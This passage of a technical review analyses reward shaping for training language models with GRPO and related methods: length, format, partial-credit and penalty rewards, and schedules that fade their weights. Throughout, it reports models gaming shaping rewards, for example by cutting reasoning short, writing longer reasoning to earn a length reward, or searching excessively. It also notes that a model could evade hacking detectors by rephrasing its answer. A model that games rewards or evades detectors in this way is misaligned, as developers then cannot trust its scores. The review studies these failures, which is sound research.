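| 1.5 billion | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO, no division by standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
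| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO did better on both measures, by two or three points in accuracy. More surprisingly, the correctness reward crowded out the format reward in the run without division. A likely reason is that a correctness gap can be six times as large as a format gap, and without division the updates keep that ratio. With division, a group whose answers tie on correctness produces a full-sized update about format. This amplification probably helped these models learn the format, although it ruined Wang's household agents.

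### A length limit that cost accuracy

Length is a harder case, because long reasoning helps on difficult problems. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. Each answer earned a reward of 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens.

Under both methods, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed near its maximum. Under GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter.

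The next table shows the results on the 2024 AIME, the one of the five test sets where all three models most often exceeded 4,000 tokens before training. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens during testing.

| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Answers over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Before | 29.8 | 91.5 |
| | GRPO | 23.1 | 10.8 |
| | GDPO | 29.4 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Before | 55.4 | 85.6 |
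| | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Before | 63.7 | 71.3 |
| | GRPO | 54.6 | 2.5 |
| | GDPO | 56.9 | 0.1 |

All six trained models scored lower on AIME than before training, by up to nine points, even though training also rewarded correct answers. Accuracy on the other four test sets mostly held steady or rose, so the models probably cut short the long reasoning that many AIME problems needed. This fits the definition of gaming the shaping reward, although a developer who needs short answers might accept the loss. The shaping reward may have reduced accuracy by more than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues report no run trained for correctness alone, which might have ended above the starting point.

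GDPO's tighter control of length may come from how it treats rare violations. In a group of eight correct and eight wrong answers, where one of the wrong answers is too long, ordinary GRPO penalises the extra length exactly as much as the mistake. GDPO penalises the extra length about twice as much as the mistake, because it normalises the length reward separately, which increases the penalty for a violation this rare. This doesn't explain why GDPO also gave higher accuracy.

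### Lowering the weight or adding a gate

A developer who cares more about correctness would naturally lower the weight of the length reward. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. Both methods remove the overall scale of the rewards, so halving the length weight has nearly the same effect as doubling the correctness weight.

They also tried a gate, which gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table gives AIME accuracy followed by the share of answers over the limit, both in per cent. Before training, the figures were 55.4 and 85.6.

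| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 50.2, 2.1 | 53.1, 0.2 |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1, 2.3 | 53.8, 0.8 |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3, 4.9 | 54.7, 3.9 |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3, 29.2 | 57.7, 12.3 |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5, 43.8 | 57.7, 32.1 |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8, 51.2 | 57.7, 32.8 |

Halving the weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Accuracy under GRPO rose by three points as the weight fell, but without the gate it never returned to its starting level. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights alone don't reliably set priorities between an easy reward and a hard one, which is slightly too pessimistic given the rise in accuracy.

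An example shows why the gate works better. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time with long reasoning and never within 4,000 tokens. Long answers then get an average reward of 0.2. An ungated length reward with a weight of 0.25 gives every short answer 0.25, so the model gets more reward for short wrong answers than for long reasoning. Lowering the weight to 0.1 would reverse this, but not on a problem that the model solves only 5% of the time. With the gate, a short wrong answer gets no reward, so the average reward is higher for long reasoning at any weight.

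With the gate, answers also shortened more slowly early in training, and correctness dipped only slightly. But the gate weakened the length limit, and between 12% and 51% of AIME answers exceeded it. At full weight, GRPO averaged 68.3% over the five test sets both with and without the gate. With a gate and a weight of 0.25, the average was 70.6% under GRPO and 71.2% under GDPO, compared with 68.0% before training. AIME has only 30 problems, so these averages are better evidence than the differences of one or two points in the table.

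### A reward for code that runs

In the coding experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems, with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward gated on passing all of them. Some runs added a third, ungated reward, equal to 1 for any program that ran without crashing, even if its output was wrong. The table shows averages over the four test sets.

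| Training | Tests passed (%) | Programs that crash or don't compile (%) | Answers over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.5 | 34.8 | 79.4 |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0 | 12.8 | 12.1 |

A program that does nothing would earn the third reward in full, but the models evidently didn't just write such programs, because they passed about as many tests as before. The reward cut crashes by about seven points under both GRPO and GDPO, while the share of tests passed rose by one point under GRPO and fell by 1.4 under GDPO. Many of the programs that no longer crashed presumably still gave wrong output, so the drop in crashes alone would make the reward look much more useful than it was.

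### Partial credit for a search agent

Easy rewards are most useful when the verifier hardly ever accepts an answer. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to answer questions with the help of a Wikipedia search tool. The training questions need two to four linked facts. All runs used GRPO with groups of five, and only the reward differed:

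- Exact match gives 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer and 0 otherwise.
- Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Pierre Curie", one word of two matches and the reward is 0.5.
- Token-F1 with a floor also gives 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference.

The table gives the share of exact matches on seven test sets, using the best version of the model from the first 180 steps. Before training, the share was 9.2%.

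| Reward | Run 1 (%) | Run 2 (%) | Run 3 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Token-F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| Token-F1 with a floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 |

Training on exact match gave the fewest exact matches in all three runs, probably because many groups of answers had tied rewards. Early in training, under 5% of answers matched exactly, so roughly four in every five groups of five answers contained no success and produced no update. Partial credit gives those answers different rewards. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so they could not confirm this explanation, but updates were smallest under exact match in every run.

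The evidence is suggestive but not strong. If the rewards made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last in all three runs about 4% of the time, and at least one of them would do so 11% of the time. Jayadas and colleagues also picked each run's best version using the same test sets they report. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain token-F1 in the third run clearly larger than the resulting error. When that run continued to step 310, exact match recovered to 31.8%, so it may just have started slowly. Larger groups might have helped as much as partial credit.

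The rewards also affected whether the model finished its answers. On the questions that need several facts, 22.8% of attempts ended without an answer after training on exact match, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% with the floor. An attempt that ran past 8,192 tokens earned nothing. Under exact match, a finished wrong answer also earned nothing, so training gave little incentive to finish. With partial credit, the token limit worked like a mild reward for shorter attempts. In the longest token-F1 run, the average attempt shrank from 6,435 tokens to 3,694, although no reward included a length term.

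The floor rewarded wrong answers, as Zhou and colleagues' derivation predicts. In the third run, it produced the highest training reward of the three but the lowest rate of exact matches during training, 20.5% against 21.9% for plain token-F1. On the test sets, though, the floor and plain token-F1 did about equally well. The floor apparently taught the model to finish its answers, which it must do to get them right.

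Partial credit doesn't always help. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger research agents, with at least 3 billion parameters, in which a token-F1 reward did worse than an exact-match reward because the model stopped giving final answers. Adding a penalty reversed the result. Nobody has established why the larger agents stopped giving final answers and the smaller model didn't.

### Penalties for skipped or misplaced reasoning

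All of these rewards encourage a feature that the developer wants. A penalty can instead target a known way of gaming the verifier. When a model answers multiple-choice medical questions, a verifier that checks only the chosen letter also accepts a correct guess without any reasoning. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used the reward

R = 1.0 × verifier reward − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

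The verifier reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The answer penalty applies when the text in the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small language model converts both texts into lists of numbers and measures their similarity, which sets the size of the penalty. The structure penalty applies when the model being trained writes too many words before the reasoning section begins.

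The penalties reduce the reward for guessing but don't eliminate it. If an answer reveals the correct option with a similarity of 0.8 and still counts as correctly formatted, it earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which is more than a well-reasoned wrong answer earns.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. They used REINFORCE instead of GRPO. REINFORCE is an older algorithm that compares each reward with a predicted one. They tested the models on 200 similar questions and 200 from a different collection. The "no penalties" models had supervised training and a verifier reward. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the hacking rate, both in per cent.

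| Model | Questions | Before training | No penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Similar | 41, 3 | 41, 11 | 42, 6 |
| Llama 3.2 | Different | 18, 30 | 20, 32 | 15, 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | Similar | 10, 60 | 34, 23 | 40, 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Different | 12, 57 | 19, 45 | 19, 20 |

The penalties clearly reduced detected hacking in Qwen2.5. The results for Llama are mixed, and with 200 questions the differences could easily be due to chance. On the different questions, Llama's accuracy fell and its hacking rate rose.

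A larger problem is that the hacking rate comes from the same detectors as the penalties. A model that learned to give away the answer in unusual words would avoid the penalties, and the hacking rate would not count those responses. In a separate evaluation, 15 people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses more than five times as often as the untrained model's, but their preference may reflect the rest of the training instead of the penalties.

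### Comparing sums, gates, bounds and penalties

Another option is to limit how much a reward can grow. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested such bounds on scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. Their method subtracts the score r₀ of a reference answer and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r₀))

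An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, and one 8 points higher gets 0.9997. Very high scores, which are the most likely to be errors, therefore bring almost no extra reward.

With Gemma2-2B and proximal policy optimisation, the unbounded score kept rising while a separate judge preferred the model's answers less and less often. The bounded version ended with the highest preference rate of the methods compared. A bound that moved with the running average of the scores failed, probably because it rose as the model learned to exploit the scorer. Fu and colleagues say their method gives developers more time to stop training, but that hacking is still unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

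GRPO could undo much of this protection, because in a group with no larger differences in reward, it would turn the gap between 0.98 and 0.9997 into a full-sized update. A bound also limits only the reward for a single answer. In the mathematics experiment, the length reward was capped at 1, but training still increased it at the expense of correct answers.

| Form of combination | Gaming the shaping reward | Gaming the verifier |
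|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Occurred with the length reward of Liu and colleagues | No protection |
| Gate on correctness | Largely prevented in the same experiment | No protection, since any accepted answer can earn the bonus |
| Bound | Delayed for Fu and colleagues, with a learned reward model and no verifier | Not tested |
| Penalty | Not tested with independent detectors | Fewer detected cases in three of four comparisons by Tarek and Beheshti |

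Even a gated bonus can encourage a model to game the verifier, as the bonus for brevity did in Singh and colleagues' early runs.

Only the penalties directly targeted gaming of the verifier. Under GRPO, equal penalties would cancel if every answer in a group skipped the reasoning, so a developer needs to introduce the penalty while the model still reasons in some of its answers.

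## How the weight of a shaping reward is scheduled over training

Most of the experiments so far kept the shaping reward's weight constant throughout training. But a reward that helps a model while it fails at nearly every problem may be useless or harmful once the model can solve problems without help. Annealing gradually reduces the weight to zero, so the model gets guidance while correct answers are rare and finishes training on the verifier reward alone.

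Suppose a developer reduces the invented bonus for lines that begin with "Check:" in a straight line from 0.2 to zero over 400 updates, hoping that training will come to favor correct answers over padding. At first, a failed answer padded with ten such lines earns more than a correct answer with one. The correct answer starts to earn more at about update 178, when the bonus falls to about 0.11, and by update 400 the padding earns nothing. The plan fails if 178 updates of rewarding padding leave the model producing no correct answers, because training then has none to reinforce.

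### Where the idea comes from

Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle and play other physical games against each other. A body that can't stand up never wins, so they added a dense exploration reward for basic skills such as standing and moving. At each point in training the agent received

α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × reward for winning

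and α fell linearly to zero. After that, only winning counted.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) gave the idea a more theoretical form in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts with a heuristic h(s), an estimate of the future reward from state s, and trains on the reward r + (1 − m)γh(s′) with the discount mγ. When m is 0, the agent maximizes the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The heuristic term shrinks as m rises, and at m = 1 the agent is trained on the original problem. Raising m to 1 during training therefore lengthens the planning horizon as the agent gains experience, and errors in the heuristic don't affect the final objective.

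Both schedules' guarantees cover only the final objective, so an agent can still fail during training. One of Wang's household agents, for example, collapsed as the shaping reward's weight was slowly reduced.

### A potential with a changing weight

A fading weight can also break the guarantee of potential-based shaping. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the classical result assumes the potential stays fixed over time.

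Let w(k) be the weight at move k of an episode. The obvious way to fade the shaping reward is to multiply it by the current weight, which gives w(k)[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]. The potentials then no longer cancel, because the agent gains a state's potential at one weight on arrival and loses it at a lower weight on departure. Take γ = 1 and an episode that passes through potentials of 0, 0.9 and 0, with a weight of 1 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. The rewards are +0.9 and −0.45, so the agent keeps 0.45 for reaching the high-potential state before the weight fell.

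The correct form applies the next move's weight to the new state:

γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

This is ordinary potential-based shaping with w(k)Φ(s) as the potential. In the example, the rewards become +0.45 and −0.45. In general, they sum to −w(0)Φ(s₀) if the potential is zero at the end, and the agent can't influence that amount.

In language-model training, the weight usually changes only between updates, so every token of an answer has the same weight, w(k+1) equals w(k), and the condition holds without correction. The condition matters when an agent's episode is so long that the weight changes partway through. A related problem arises when the algorithm learns from old answers scored at an earlier weight, or uses a second network that still predicts rewards at that weight.

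Changing the weight can cause another problem in GRPO, which compares answers within a group. Suppose two wrong answers have equal shaping scores, but the program weights one score by 0.10 and the other by 0.09. Their rewards then differ by up to 0.01, and if the group would otherwise be tied, that difference can become a full-sized advantage. The program should therefore use the same weight for the whole group.

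Most of the rewards that developers fade aren't potential-based, so the only protection is that their weight eventually reaches zero.

### Why a linear fade may not fade

Under GRPO even that protection can arrive very late, because the shaping weight cancels in tied groups, as an earlier section derived.

Suppose a developer lowers the shaping weight λ from 0.1 to zero over 400 updates, and ε is one millionth. In each group of four answers, one wrong answer has a shaping score of 1 and the other wrong answers have 0. The mixed group includes one correct answer, which also has a shaping score of 0. The table shows how much larger the first wrong answer's advantage is than that of the other wrong answers.

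| Update | Shaping weight λ | Gap in a mixed group | Gap in a tied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.31 |
| 300 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 2.31 |
| 399 | 0.00025 | 0.0006 | 2.29 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed group the shaping reward fades as planned, but in the tied group it keeps 99% of its effect through update 399 and loses all of it at update 400, when its weight reaches zero. Raising ε to one ten-thousandth helps only a little, since the gap at update 399 is still 1.20.

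Exponential decay doesn't solve this either. If λ starts at 0.1 and halves every 50 updates, the gap in the tied group takes about 770 updates, or 15 halvings of λ, to shrink by half.

The shaping reward's influence then depends mainly on how many groups are tied. In a collapse like that of Wang's agents, this influence can grow even as λ falls, and a chart of λ would not show it.

### A fading bonus for guided answers

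Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, fade a bonus that only correct answers can earn. The model writes eight answers to each mathematics problem. It also writes a guided answer, for which the prompt first shows a worked solution to a different problem. If the guided answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight at random. In one version of the method it also earns a bonus, so that its reward at update t is

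1 + α(1 − t/T), with α = 1 and T = 400

A guided answer is therefore worth 2 at the start, 1.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. The aim is to make the model imitate guided answers early and rely on its own later.

The gate excludes wrong answers, so the bonus can't reward them. But the fade works only in some groups. Each cell in the next table gives the advantage of the guided answer, followed by that of each correct answer the model wrote without guidance. The table's bonus of 0.0025 is the value at update 399.

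| Correct answers among the other seven | Bonus 1 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 0.0025 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65, none | +2.65, none | +2.65, none | +2.65, none |
| 3 | +1.98, +0.54 | +1.61, +0.75 | +1.00, +1.00 | +1.00, +1.00 |
| 7 | +2.65, −0.38 | +2.65, −0.38 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0, 0 |

On a problem that the model can't solve alone, the bonus makes no difference at any size, because it only multiplies the single nonzero reward. On a problem that the model always solves, any bonus at all makes its own correct answers less likely, right up to the last update. Only the middle row follows the schedule. As the model improves, it meets more problems of the last kind, so the bonus may well gain influence while its nominal size shrinks. (Huang and colleagues also reweight the tokens of guided answers, which changes the size of those updates but not the advantages.)

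The next table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on six mathematics benchmarks and, separately, on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Model | GRPO | Guided answers, no bonus | Guided answers, fading bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.4, 59.0 | 52.5, 57.1 | 51.4, 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5, 72.9 | 65.7, 74.3 | 65.0, 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.4, 50.4 | 53.2, 51.6 | 53.4, 52.8 |

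The guided answers account for nearly all the improvement in mathematics. The bonus lowered the two Qwen3 models' mathematics scores by about a point, and raised all three models' average on the other benchmarks by one to three points. The smallest model's gain came entirely from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where its accuracy rose from 27.8% to 36.4%, while its accuracy on the other two benchmarks fell slightly.

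These runs compare an annealed bonus with no bonus. None kept the bonus constant, so they provide no evidence that annealing it helped. Annealing was also meant to let the model train on the verifier reward alone, but it never does, because the bonus reaches zero only when training ends.

### Moving the emphasis from format to correctness

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of scheduling in *ToolRL*. They used GRPO with groups of four to train models to call software tools, and rewarded both format and correctness. They reasoned that format is easy, so the model should learn it before the emphasis moves to correct calls.

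They compared two schedules with two constant settings. Because GRPO removes the overall scale of the rewards, what matters is the range of the format reward relative to that of the correctness reward. In the main constant setting, format ranges from 0 to 1 and correctness from −3 to 3, a ratio of 1:6. The abrupt schedule changes both ranges at update 30, because the format reward had usually risen sharply by then. The gradual schedule uses

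format from −2 + p to 2 − p, correctness from −2 − p to 2 + p

where p rises from 0 to 1 over training. The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, in per cent.

| Setting | Format range to correctness range | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1:6 | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Constant, equal maximum | 1:2 | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
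| Abrupt | 1:2, then 1:12 | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
| Gradual | 1:1, moving to 1:3 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that changing the reward weights smoothly helps and changing them abruptly harms, but the evidence of harm is weak. The run with equal maximum rewards never changes its weights, yet in every model it shows more than half of the abrupt schedule's performance loss. The smooth and abrupt schedules also start and end at different ratios, so smoothness is not the only difference between them. An abrupt change from 1:1 to 1:3 would have been a better comparison because it would have matched the smooth schedule's ratios.

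Compared with the ordinary constant setting, the gradual schedule scored half a point lower on one model and 0.8 and 2.8 points higher on the others. These results are encouraging but could easily be noise, especially since scores on single skills vary widely. For example, the smallest model correctly declined irrelevant tools in 56% of cases after constant training and in 11% after the abrupt schedule, while its accuracy on one of the benchmark's basic sets of tool calls was 78.0% after both.

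None of these runs removes the format reward. Even the abrupt schedule only halves it, so a tied group still produces a full-sized update based on format at the end of training.

Qian and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of schedule, which makes a reward harder to earn as training goes on. They added a reward for long reasoning, equal to the reasoning's length divided by a target and capped at 1. The target stayed at 512 tokens in one version and rose steadily to 1,024 in the other.

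| Length reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Constant target | 33.2 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| Rising target | 28.5 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

The Qwen models wrote longer reasoning, earned more of the length reward and called tools less accurately. This fits the definition of gaming the shaping reward, although Qian and colleagues describe it as overthinking. Scheduling the target made the results slightly worse in all three models, and changing a reward's timing is unlikely to help if the reward encourages the wrong behaviour.

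### Switching between a shaped reward and a strict one

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) blends two complete rewards instead of fading one component. The hard reward gives 1 for a correct answer and about 0.2 for the right format, with the total capped at 1. A correct answer already reaches the cap, so only wrong answers can gain from the format bonus.

The continuous reward has four parts. It gives partial credit for a number close to the right one, and adds credit for text to which the model assigns high probability, for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and for signs of careful reasoning, such as length, mathematical symbols and words that mark a step. A model can produce all of these signs without reasoning well. Sahoo notes that it might insert words such as "first" and "second" with no logic behind them.

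One schedule uses only the continuous reward for the first 50 updates, shifts the weight linearly to the hard reward over the next 100, and uses only the hard reward for the last 50. Another does the reverse. Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics problems using GRPO with groups of four, and tested each version on 100 problems.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
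| Hard throughout | 40 | 0.862 |
| Continuous throughout | 28 | 0.911 |
| Continuous, then hard | 33 | 0.755 |
| Hard, then continuous | 33 | 0.904 |

According to the abstract, hybrid rewards improve stability and speed of convergence over either pure reward. The table contradicts the claim about stability, since the switch from continuous to hard rewards had the lowest stability of all and the other hybrid was between the two pure rewards. The stability score isn't a good guide anyway, because it is 1 / (1 + the variance of the reward). That variance will rise when a run changes from partial credit to mostly zeros and ones, even if the model learns smoothly.

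The claim about speed relies on a measure that can't distinguish between the schedules. Sahoo defines convergence as the update at which a run first reached its best accuracy, and reports update 5 for the hard reward and update 4 for the other three. But the schedules don't begin to change their weights until update 50.

With 100 test problems and one random seed, the seven-point gap between the hard reward and the hybrids is about as large as the expected sampling error. The twelve-point gap to the continuous reward is somewhat more convincing. It also fits the training log, where the continuous run quickly maximised easy parts of the reward, such as the probability of its text, but made little progress on correctness.

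The cancellation of weights may have kept the hybrid from becoming strict on schedule. At update 149, the continuous reward has a weight of 0.01, but it still determines the whole update in a group where all four answers are wrong and have the same format. The continuous reward has so many parts that it hardly ever gives all four answers the same score.

### Tightening the target instead of the weight

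A schedule can also keep the weight fixed and change what the model must do to earn the reward. *Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) does this with answer length. Its length reward rises linearly from zero to a maximum when the answer meets a budget of L tokens, then falls linearly back to zero at 2L. During training, L drops from 256 tokens to 87, and the prompt states the current budget.

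In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on grade-school problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. With a constant target of 87 tokens, accuracy on similar problems was 82.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 83.6%. With a shrinking target, accuracy was 86.2%, and the answers were almost as short, at 89 tokens against 87. The gap was wider on SVAMP, a set of reworded problems, where accuracy was 85.0% with the shrinking target and 77.7% with the constant one. The shrinking target probably helped because the model could first learn to solve the problems with room to reason, and the verifier then kept rewarding solutions that stayed correct as they got shorter.

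Hammoud and colleagues also varied the number of cuts used to lower the target from 256 to 87, while keeping training at 600 updates. With n cuts, each one multiplies the target by (87/256)^(1/n). They averaged results over five test sets.

| Cuts | Updates between cuts | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 52.4 | 248 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 150 | 57.9 | 135 | 37.4 |
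| 7 | 75 | 57.9 | 115 | 38.4 |

This is only weak evidence for gradual change, because the difference comes from a single test set. Without MATH500, a set of competition problems, the three averages are 63.1%, 63.1% and 62.7%. Strangely, the run with one cut also produced the longest answers, even though it spent half its training at the final target of 87 tokens, longer than either of the others. Something largely unrelated to the number of cuts may have gone wrong in that run, and a repeat with other random seeds would settle it.

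The shape of the curve made a modest difference. Average accuracy was 60.0% with three equal drops, to roughly 200, 143 and 87 tokens, and 57.9% with three exponential drops. Equal drops allow the model more tokens in the middle of training, and most of the gain came from the harder problems. Changing the constant weights had an effect of similar size. Accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 85.4% to 87.3% when correctness had twice the weight of length instead of half.

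In this method, the length reward is as strong at the last update as at the first, so training doesn't end on the verifier reward alone. A wrong answer of the right length can earn the length reward. Kimi's developers instead delayed their length penalty, as a later section describes.

### Fading a multiplier

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes a weight that GRPO's normalisation can't cancel. It trains agents that search for documents over dozens of turns. When the record of earlier turns grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the turns that mattered. The program compares these citations across the group. If at least two failed attempts and no successful one cite a similar turn, the program multiplies that turn's negative advantage by a penalty weight of 1 or more. It likewise increases the positive advantage of turns cited only by successful attempts.

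Yin and colleagues start the penalty weight high and lower it during training. They intend the strong early penalties to stop the agent from repeating useless searches, and the weaker later ones to leave more room for exploration.

Because the program multiplies the advantage after normalisation, halving the multiplier halves the credit. For an attempt with an advantage of −1, lowering the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 changes the turn's advantage from −2 to −1.5. The multiplier has no effect in a tied group, so the method can't reward a feature on its own there, but it also can't help on problems the agent always fails.

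On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for search agents, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% with the full method and 34.9% without the penalty. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 40.6% and 26.5%. The test had 83 questions, so the larger model's gap is ten questions. Without the penalty, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues suspect that it was over-optimising the extra credit for cited turns, which would be a form of reward hacking even though nobody added a reward. These ablations are good evidence for the penalty, but they don't compare the fading penalty with a constant one, so the case for fading it depends on the argument about exploration.

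### Letting a development set decide

In all the schedules so far, the developer fixes the timing in advance. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, instead base the schedule on measured progress. They train models to reason about court cases, with a primary reward for the final evaluation measures and six shaping rewards. Three of these check format, one checks writing style, one checks that the cited statutes exist, and one checks that they fit the conclusion.

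Only one of the six shaping rewards is active at a time, with a weight of 1. At regular intervals the program scores the model on a development set of held-out cases separate from the final test. If the best score so far has risen by less than a threshold over the last H evaluations, the program retires the active shaping reward, restores the model and optimiser state from the best checkpoint, and activates the next shaping reward. After retiring all six, it continues training on the primary reward alone.

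Suppose H is 3, the threshold is 0.01, and six evaluations give 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69. At the sixth evaluation the best score is still 0.74, as it was at the third, so the program drops the shaping reward and restores the model from the third evaluation. If the model had begun to game the shaping reward after the third evaluation, the rollback would erase what it had learned.

This design avoids two of the problems above. Because the weight drops from 1 to exactly 0, the shaping reward stops having any effect in tied groups, and the rollback means the model doesn't have to recover from bad guidance. However, the design requires extra computation. The rollback also resets the counter that measures the training budget, so the discarded updates don't count towards it, and a fair comparison would have to add them back.

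On a benchmark of Chinese court cases, supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 0.641 to 0.767, and scheduled reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.779. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.337, 0.621 and 0.645. Reinforcement learning added 0.012 and 0.024, a small part of each model's total gain. These figures only compare scores before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't separate the effect of the schedule from that of further training. Hu and colleagues found that the order of the six rewards had only a limited effect.

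If the development score comes from the same kind of check as the primary reward, a shaping reward that helps the model fool the check will look useful, and the program will keep it under this rule.

### Adding process rewards late

Annealing is based on the assumption that a model needs the most help at the start of training. A 2026 study of plug-and-play verifiers used the opposite order, training on outcomes alone for 50 updates and then adding process rewards. It reported 60.18% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, against 57.73% for its comparison.

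Introducing the shaping reward late may reduce the influence of an unreliable process score on what the model learns, because fewer groups of sampled answers fail completely after some training on outcomes. A late start also gives the developer a record of how the model behaves without process rewards. But it gives up the main benefit of shaping, which is helping with problems the model can't yet solve at all.

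A difference of 2.5 points on one benchmark is thin evidence for either order, and Sahoo's small experiment found no difference between the two.

### Which studies test the schedule

Good results from training with a schedule don't show that the schedule helped unless the study also compares it with the same reward at a constant weight.

| Study | What changes during training | Main comparison | Evidence on gaming |
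|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Format relative to correctness | Two constant settings | Separate reward curves |
| Sahoo | Mix of two rewards | Each reward throughout | Separate curves for the parts of the continuous reward |
| Hammoud and colleagues | Target length | Constant target, other schedules | Accuracy and length only |
| Huang and colleagues | Bonus for guided answers | No bonus | None reported for the bonus |
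| Yin and colleagues | Penalty multiplier | No penalty | Excessive searching, accuracy of citations |
| Hu and colleagues | Which shaping reward is active | Model before this stage | A separate diagnostic experiment |

Only the first three test a schedule in this sense, and none of them fades a single shaping reward to zero while keeping everything else fixed. Wang's runs come closest, and they also provide the most direct measurement of gaming, a record of perfect predictions alongside failed tasks.

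A shaping reward that fades linearly from 0.1 to zero has an average weight of 0.05, so it gives the model less shaping in total than a constant weight of 0.1. Comparing only these two schedules can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of total shaping. A researcher would also need runs at a constant 0.05 and at zero, with the same number of updates in every run and several random seeds. Under GRPO, the researcher would also have to report the size of the advantages, because both constant weights produce almost the same updates in groups where the verifier gives every response the same reward.

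### Choosing a schedule

Before choosing a schedule, a developer can check whether the shaping reward is worth using. In a run on the verifier reward alone, the developer can count the tied groups, in which every answer to a prompt gets the same reward. If there are few, shaping can add little by breaking ties. On problems the model sometimes solves, the developer can also compare the shaping scores of correct and wrong answers to the same prompt. If correct answers don't score higher, the shaping reward will probably mislead the model on problems it never solves, where the verifier reward can't correct it.

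When to begin fading a shaping reward depends on what the model has learned. Qian and colleagues chose update 30 from the average format reward, but the spread of that reward within each group of answers is a better guide. Mahrooghi and colleagues proved that a reward cancels out when every answer in the group earns it, so it does not need to be faded then. If a few answers still miss the reward, it can cause large updates.

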